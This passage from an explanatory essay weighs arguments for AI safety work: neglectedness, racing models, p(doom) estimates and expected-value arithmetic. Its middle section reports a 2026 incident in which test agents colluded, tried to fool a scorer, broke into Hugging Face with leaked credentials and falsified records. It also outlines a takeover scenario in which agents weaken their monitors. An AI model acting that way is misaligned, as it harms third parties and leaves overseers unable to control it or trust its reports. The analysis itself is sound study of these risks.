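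The argument also weakens as funding grows. If the field grows from 600 people to 6,000, the next researcher is worth a tenth as much, even if the danger has not changed. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs current headcounts and budgets.

The same reasoning applies to the comparison with capability research. If the 60,000 people in the example work on capabilities, the next researcher would do more good in safety unless doubling capability research is worth more than a hundred times as much as doubling safety research. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon and thinks the danger is slight might believe it is worth that much.

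### Why society might supply too little safety

A field's small size doesn't show that society underinvests in it unless there is also reason to think that ordinary incentives fail. Economists would recognise several such reasons in AI safety.

Companies do not pay for all the harm they cause. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI-generated sexual images, where the victims bear costs that the developer does not pay. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that companies may spend too little on prevention when the harm comes long after the decision that caused it.

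An AI catastrophe is an unusual externality because the developers would suffer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster harms every competitor equally. Sharing the risk gives developers a personal reason for caution, but not a strong enough one. If a company's founders accept a two percent risk of death for a chance at enormous wealth and influence, everyone else faces the same risk without that chance and without having agreed to it.

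Safety knowledge is also partly a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily make them pay. If a $10 million research project would save each of three companies $4 million in accidents, it is worth $12 million to the industry, but no company would fund it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. As one remedy, it considers a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that could fund shared research from compulsory premiums. The reasoning is weaker for work on a company's own product, since rivals may gain little from it.

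People who are not yet born can neither buy safer products nor vote for governments that require them. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person should expect to do ten times as much good there, by that person's own values, because society tends to stop funding a problem once it judges that another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Anyone who gives future people more weight than society does will think it stopped too early. This part of the argument borrows from the utilitarian one, and people who give future generations little weight can reject it while accepting the points about externalities and public goods.

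### Racing to the precipice

Competition is another reason for underinvestment, because a company that takes precautions may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

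A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e = 0, the team does not care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain and the cost are equal:

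s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because differences in capability then decide more of the outcome and cutting corners decides less. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

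| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

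These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that the first AI determines the whole outcome, and that teams cannot make binding agreements, so they are not estimates of p(doom). The model also assumes that complete safety removes all danger, which means every disaster in it comes from skipping precautions. If alignment is hard even for a careful team, the model leaves out much of the risk. If precautions barely slow a team down, or coming second is nearly as good as winning, it exaggerates the pressure to race.

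In the model, safety research could help during a race if it produced a technique that halved how much each precaution slows a team, and every team adopted it. If no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities, this has the same effect as doubling μ. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk would fall from 50 percent to zero for two teams and from 80 to 60 percent for five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the pressure to win from the externality by modeling three companies that compete for a commercial prize and each bear only part of the danger their speed creates. When the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize closes over nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule on speed. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and the average of the two calculations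 is 65 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the average is 44 percent. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed, so these figures show how much competition it would take to explain such a race and do not measure competition between real companies.

There is also some experimental evidence of competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had expected a higher maximum to make people more careful, but found no significant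 difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment does not provide evidence about externalities. The players were also not running AI companies. However, more than 1,200 employees of such companies have signed a petition that describes the same pressure, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

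### Neglected for good reasons

A problem can be neglected because it is unimportant or because nobody can solve it. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when people have bad reasons for avoiding the problem. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes study how to prevent the underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the task is very hard.

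A problem may be neglected because it is unimportant or insoluble, and the framework accounts for this by also scoring importance and tractability. But both scores are uncertain for AI safety, and other people's lack of interest is some evidence that they are low. The best reply is that externalities, public goods and racing would keep funding low even if the problem were important and soluble. Low funding is therefore weaker evidence against AI safety than it would be against a new consumer product, whose inventor could expect to profit.

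Doubts about whether anyone can solve alignment also have to be very strong to outweigh a large difference in neglectedness. Suppose a solution needs between 1,000 and 10 million years of one person's work, with every tenfold range equally likely. Each doubling of effort within those limits then has about a 7.5 percent chance of reaching the solution. A 50 percent chance that no solution exists lowers this to about 3.8 percent. That halves the value of adding a researcher, but the value is still a hundred times greater in a field a hundred times smaller. The objection is stronger for someone who thinks a solution exists but would almost certainly arrive too late.

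### Commercial reasons for safety

Companies lose customers when their products fail, so they already have reasons to make AI reliable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little, because the firms capture part of the benefit of a safer model.

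Tsoy's result challenges the view that competition always reduces safety. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had argued from economic theory and other industries that firms in highly competitive markets with costs like those of AI tend to underinvest in safety, but acknowledged that direct studies of the AI market were lacking. The two positions are compatible if competition improves safety where customers notice failures and reduces it where precautions delay a release and the harm falls on others.

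Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where commercial incentives for safety are probably weakest. Customers can't punish a company for a kind of failure that has never happened, and a catastrophe could kill the customers who would otherwise switch to a competitor. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse.

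Counting only the people who work directly on safety can still overstate how neglected it is, because commercial work also contributes. 80,000 Hours calls this contribution indirect effort and accounts for it by lowering the tractability score. Suppose 600 people work directly on safety, and companies' reliability work contributes as much as another 5,400 would. One more researcher would then be joining an effective field of 6,000, and would achieve a tenth as much as an estimate based on the 600 alone. This correction could be large for ordinary reliability but very small for stopping a superintelligent system from deceiving its developers.

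### Safety gains that come with capability

Capability research may also solve some safety problems without anyone trying to. "Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on the two alignment tests closely tracked general capability, but results for other safety tests varied widely. On every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
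|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to obtain harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

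About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to leave problems that bigger models will probably solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. They also warned that improvement on many tests might not reduce the overall risk, because a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons, which GPT-2 was too weak to do.

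Later studies have mostly supported this mixed picture. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9 percent between training computation and honesty. The lower honesty would not have been visible in a test that counted only correct answers.

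In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, in some cases negatively. Even tests of the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so they do not seem specific to the systems that Ren and colleagues tested.

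AI agents may be a better guide to future risks than chatbots because they can act on their own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that among models released in 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on knowledge tests tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), although this correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. Models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety between developers. The study can't show why, but the differences suggest that something other than general capability, possibly the developers' safety training, affects how agents behave.

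In the neglectedness argument, safety gains that come with capability also count as indirect effort. An extra safety researcher working on common misconceptions adds much less value because the much larger capability field is already solving that problem. The same discount doesn't apply to work on sycophancy, dishonesty under pressure or dangerous knowledge, where more capable models have often done worse.

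## The high-p(doom) argument: catastrophe is likely by default

The high-p(doom) argument concerns p, the probability of catastrophe. Its best-known advocates work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI holds that human extinction is the default outcome of superintelligence unless governments halt its development. Its research leaders would put the probability above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon. Other researchers start from similar premises and reach much lower estimates.

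### How training could lead to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), MIRI's co-founder and its president, make the case for a general audience in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. They begin with how developers make modern AI systems, which is by adjusting billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well on training tasks, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different sets of aims could produce the same training scores but lead to very different behaviour later. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, and their descendants now make sweeteners with almost no calories, which someone watching those ancestors eat fruit could hardly have predicted.

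MIRI regards solving problems over a long period as essentially the same as pursuing goals, so companies that want AI to carry out long projects will end up with systems that pursue goals. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to seek the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The book illustrates this with Sable, a fictional AI that practises on mathematics problems. In MIRI's *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, this training leaves Sable with general tendencies to seek knowledge and skill and to save scarce resources.

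An AI of this kind could have reason to harm people without hating them, because they might try to switch it off and they use land and energy that it could use. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would have little reason to keep them around unless it cared about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. A spectator cannot predict the program's moves but can predict who will win. They also think humanity may get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, and developers can test and correct an AI that is too weak to take over. If an AI strong enough to take over has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct it. Developers therefore need safety methods that work the first time on a system more powerful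 than any they have tested. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

A probability near 90 percent requires each of these claims to hold in a strong form. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) accepts that a wide variety of goals must favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity, and that it is not enough for AI systems to find power useful. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, but it might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, depending on how easily it could win.

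The likelihood of catastrophe also depends on which goals training produces. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and rightly adds that not knowing the details does not make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. But developers do not pick these goals at random. They train on human writing and penalise the bad behaviour they notice, and nobody knows how far this narrows the range.

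### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides a similar argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
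| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

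Carlsmith called the result an unstable, subjective estimate of about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise differs greatly from Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Carlsmith also expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power. But a developer only needs one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, with whatever limits and monitoring are in place. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would reveal many failures unless the AI was hiding them.

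The later premises leave room for people to react. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure that did $1 trillion of damage. Damage on that scale would be about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, but still far from the end of human control.

The two estimates measure slightly different things. MIRI's figure has no deadline and assumes that governments do not act, while Carlsmith's includes a 35 percent chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If such systems are certain to be feasible, Carlsmith's original estimate rises to about 8 percent, so most of the gap has other causes. Raising the third, fourth and fifth premises to 95 percent each would bring the total to 42 percent, or 65 percent under the same assumption. The main disagreements are therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe enough in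 practice, and whether people would notice and recover from early failures.

### Does multiplying decide the answer in advance?

Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps ends up with a lower overall probability. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, the steps would need to average more than 98 percent. People may also underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. A world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, is probably one where further failures are likely. Catastrophe could also happen in a way that skips a step.

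Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems. An appendix restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two for routes that the premises miss. But using fewer premises carries its own risk, because a single broad claim can hide several conditions that must all be true.

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high p(doom). Suppose that survival requires researchers to find a reliable alignment method, every leading developer to use it, and nobody to make a fatal mistake in applying it. At 60 percent each, the chance of survival is 22 percent and p(doom) is 78 percent. Six steps towards catastrophe at 60 percent each give a p(doom) of 5 percent. Sixty percent sounds moderate in both cases, so the result depends mostly on what is listed as a step. AI Impacts, a research group that has set out the argument premise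 by premise, likewise treats its success as a quantitative question that depends on how many badly motivated systems there are, how far their goals differ from ours, how much smarter they are, and how easily they could cause destruction. Evidence about the individual steps is therefore more useful than another way of combining them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and written reasoning.

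OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", to prove it had succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag that had not been obtained in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, and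 the calculated flag would have earned a perfect score.

Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer they had imagined. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents still active.

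Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records. The falsifications METR found were small tests of a way to deceive the scorer, and agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

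The incident is fairly direct evidence that training does not reliably give AI systems the aims their developers intend. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and they understood this and looked for ways around it. But their aims were still closely tied to their assignment, since they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some other settings, which may explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. This looks more like excessive persistence than a hidden wish to replace humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a capable enough system could be just as dangerous in pursuit of a test score.

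The agents also sought power in a modest way. Of the 100 that METR examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and some reasoned that general capabilities would help their "peers". More surprisingly, several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, so that others could learn from the result. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will protect itself only when doing so serves its goal. If a group shares the goal, losing one member may not matter much.

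The attack shows much less about whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, cites Martin Alderson's observation that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running untrusted models and code. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. They also spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. The incident makes Carlsmith's third premise more likely, but it caused far less than $1 trillion of damage and provides little evidence on whether such failures would grow into a permanent loss of control.

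It also gave people a failure to learn from. The "one attempt" claim is that they may not get one when it matters. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that there will be many more such failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives the personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra's scenario starts with agents that keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems that monitor them, while the company hands over more of its work. Once governments and armies depend on the company's AI, the agents could seize power. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are a forecast, and METR did not investigate whether the July agents would have been willing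 to do more serious harm.

METR's findings have limits too. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught this model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The case against a high estimate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disputes the link between intelligence and seeking power. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, a history AI doesn't share. MIRI answers that training a system to be effective makes it behave as if it wants things, whatever its history. The July incident supports MIRI's answer, since the agents collected credentials without any sign of an urge to dominate.

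LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. This conflicts with the claim that there will be no second try, and LeCun's side is stronger here. If AI improves in small steps, and the faults of a dangerous system show up earlier in weaker ones, developers get many tries. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a gap between the systems people can learn from and the first one that can overthrow humanity. In a review of their book, the legal publication Lawfare lists three questions they leave open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. But gradual progress helps only if developers fix the causes of early failures. If they only train a system not to show the symptoms, a more capable successor may fail in the same way and hide it better.

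Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view of AI as a potential rival. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

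Much of their case rests on distinguishing between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other stages take decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex systems fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for predicting sepsis appeared accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Factories took nearly 40 years to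 gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

Economic data are broadly consistent with this view so far. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average and unemployment was still below 5 percent. If AI enters hospitals, power grids and armies as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have decades to find its faults, and there will be no single moment when everything has to work.

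AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including slow adoption and the idea that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Slow adoption is also weak protection against an AI that escapes from its developer, because it could act without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from using AI widely, and much less from developing it. The Hugging Face incident counts against this, because it happened during an internal test and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Other parts of the incident fit their view well. The agents got out through a badly isolated software store and got in with exposed credentials, which are both common security failures with known remedies.

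Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They could be right about the median even if there were a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Their essay is therefore a strong argument against MIRI's 90 percent, but a weaker one against an estimate like Carlsmith's. They advise people who are unsure to reduce the uncertainty and to make society resilient, meaning able to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose main harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

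### Why a high estimate does not need longtermism

Someone who believes that AI may well kill everyone within a few decades does not need to care about distant generations to want to prevent it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that a chance of at least 1 percent that AI causes an existential catastrophe within one's lifetime is enough reason to act. The writer Scott Alexander argued the same year that people who fear for their own lives and their families can skip the philosophy of longtermism, since in practice it seldom leads to different conclusions about such risks. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a deadline partly as a reminder that many readers or their children should live to see whether the argument was right.

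Even counting only the about eight billion people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If p(doom) were one in a billion, removing the risk entirely would save only eight. An argument based on the interests of people alive today therefore depends on the risk being substantial, unlike the utilitarian argument.

Concern for oneself and one's family is a better reason to want governments to act than to become a safety researcher. Suppose one researcher's career lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. That saves 80 lives in expectation, a remarkable achievement for one person, but it raises the researcher's own chance of survival by only one in a hundred million. A purely selfish person would not change careers for that. The argument therefore depends on some concern for strangers, though not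 for people who do not yet exist. It also leaves open whether AI's benefits to people alive today might justify taking a high risk.

### When the argument favours a halt

A very high p(doom) weakens the case for safety research if it rests on the belief that nobody can solve alignment in time. MIRI did mainly technical alignment research for most of its history but now puts policy and public communication first. The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book include a draft treaty, prepared with help from MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

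Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 percent and thinks that doubling safety research would barely reduce it. Another puts the risk at 10 percent and expects research to help a good deal. Even if both give a campaign for a worldwide halt a 10 percent chance of success, they may set different priorities.

| | Believes alignment is nearly hopeless | Believes alignment is difficult but soluble |
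|---|---|---|
| Present risk | 95% | 10% |
| Risk if safety research doubles | 94% | 7% |
| Risk if a halt succeeds | 20% | 2% |
| Expected gain from doubling research | 1 point | 3 points |
| Expected gain from campaigning for a halt | 7.5 points | 0.8 points |

The first person should campaign for a halt and the second should support research, although both want to prevent the same catastrophe. They may also want to talk about it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI, which thinks the public will respond to a blunt warning, with "incrementalists", who believe a moderate message keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen.

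The policy a pessimist should favor depends as much on why they expect catastrophe as on how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks alignment is technically very difficult has good reason to prefer a halt. But if they expect catastrophe because companies and countries will not stop racing, they should also doubt that those competitors would agree to a halt. Research that makes precautions less burdensome may then be the better hope, since competitors could adopt them without having to trust one another.

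## How the three arguments differ: one worked comparison

The expected benefit of one more unit of safety work is V × p × r, where V is the value a catastrophe would destroy, p is the probability of the catastrophe, and r is the fraction of that probability the work removes. Each of the three arguments rests mainly on a different factor, so changing one number at a time shows how they differ. The numbers here are illustrative.

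### From log-odds to lives

In the earlier formulas, r can stay the same whatever the risk. Suppose doubling the number of safety researchers removed 7 percent of any risk. A 1 percent risk would fall to 0.93 percent, which sounds plausible. But someone who put the risk at 99 percent would have to believe that the same doubling raised humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to about 8 percent, and few people that pessimistic expect so much from research.

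If progress is measured in odds, an optimist and a pessimist could agree that a breakthrough halved the odds of catastrophe while disagreeing about how many percentage points of risk it removed. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, so they are 1 when the risk is 50 percent, 19 when it is 95 percent, and 1/99 when it is 1 percent. Halving them would take a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent, a 50 percent risk to 33 percent, and a 95 percent risk to about 90 percent. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that they stretch out the probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter a great deal.

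Suppose also that returns to effort are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt expects in many research fields. With N researchers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant − b × ln(N)

Here b measures how much extra effort achieves. One more researcher raises ln(N) by about 1/N and so lowers the log-odds by b/N. A small fall in the log-odds lowers p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore:

fall in risk from one more researcher ≈ b × p(1 − p) / N

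Multiplying this by the number of lives at stake gives the expected number of lives saved. The table uses b = 0.1, so each doubling of the field cuts the odds of catastrophe by about 7 percent. This is a guess, but it is similar to one in a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that doubling the total effort might remove 5 to 10 percent of the risk. For small risks, that corresponds to a b between 0.07 and 0.15.

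With a 1 percent risk and 600 researchers, one more researcher lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 600, or 1.65 in a million. Among the eight billion people now alive, that saves 13,200 lives in expectation.

| Risk | Researchers | Lives counted | Chance that one more researcher averts catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 61 million | 132 |
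| 1% | 600 | 8 billion | 1 in 606,000 | 13,200 |
| 50% | 600 | 8 billion | 1 in 24,000 | 333,000 |
| 95% | 600 | 8 billion | 1 in 126,000 | 63,000 |
| 1% | 600 | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 606,000 | 165 million |

The last row counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the number there would be if ten billion people at a time lived for a century each over the next million years. That is low for this literature. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* mentions an Our World in Data estimate that 625 quadrillion people could still be born, which would raise the result to about a trillion lives.

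### How much each factor adds

In the first row, the risk is low, the field is crowded and only living people count, so none of the three arguments should be very persuasive. Even so, 132 lives is a lot for one career. The charities that GiveWell recommends need roughly $5,000 to save a life, so a donor could save as many lives by giving these charities $20,000 a year for 33 years. Someone who could do that would have no particular reason to choose AI safety.

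Changing any one factor breaks the tie, so any one argument can be enough. Cutting the field to 600 people multiplies the result by 100, raising the risk to 50 percent multiplies it by about 25, and counting 10¹⁴ lives multiplies it by 12,500. Someone who accepted all three changes would expect one more researcher to save about four billion lives.

The utilitarian argument has by far the largest multiplier, but also the easiest to dispute. If every later century carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about four more centuries under Thorstad's simple model. That is 40 billion lives at the same population, and the last row would fall from 165 million lives to 66,000. Moderate doubt about the value of extra lives makes less difference. Someone who thought creating a happy person was only a hundredth as good as preventing a death would still get about 1.65 million.

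Many supporters of safety work rely on moderate estimates of several factors. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance that AI dooms humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76 percent. With 600 researchers, and counting only people alive today, that estimate makes one more researcher worth about 36,000 lives. Gilson (2026) reports for the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the economist Charles Jones thinks even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large measures, so people can support them without sharing the pessimists' estimate of 90 percent.

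Because the factors are multiplied, one very small factor can also make the result small even when the others are large. A field of six people would be extremely neglected, but if the risk were one in a billion, one more researcher would save only about an eighth of a life.

### Why research gains most at middling risk

In the table, research is less valuable at a risk of 95 percent than at 50 percent, because p(1 − p) is highest at 50 percent and shrinks towards both ends. The formula is also symmetrical, so someone who puts the risk at 99 percent should value one more researcher exactly as much as someone who puts it at 1 percent.

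Suppose alignment takes some unknown amount of work, and catastrophe follows if researchers do less than that. An optimist thinks they will probably do enough anyway, and a pessimist thinks they will probably fall far short. One more researcher matters most when the outcome is close, just as one more vote matters most in a close election.

Large reductions in risk, unlike small ones, would require enormous growth in the field. With b = 0.1, halving the odds takes ten doublings, from 600 people to about 614,000. Lowering a pessimist's estimate of the risk from 95 percent to 20 percent through research, as a successful halt did in the earlier example, would mean dividing the odds by 76. That would take more than 60 doublings, but after about 24 the field would already include everyone in the world.

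The peak at middling probabilities depends on using log-odds, however. According to the same comment on the career post, if doom is likely without any safety work, there is more probability for that work to remove. If each researcher removed a fixed fraction of whatever risk exists, the value would keep rising with p, and at 95 percent it would be about 1.27 million lives instead of 63,000. That assumption could be right if the danger came from a specific technical fault that researchers had a fair chance of fixing. It is hard to reconcile with the view that many separate things would all have to go right to avoid doom.

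### The least known number

Every result in the table is proportional to b, which nobody has measured. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the best level of spending depends on a similar product of how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. Jones roughly assumes that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size. With b = 0.1, 1 percent more researchers would lower a small risk by ten times as much. Using Jones's cautious figure would reduce the estimate of 13,200 lives to about 1,300.

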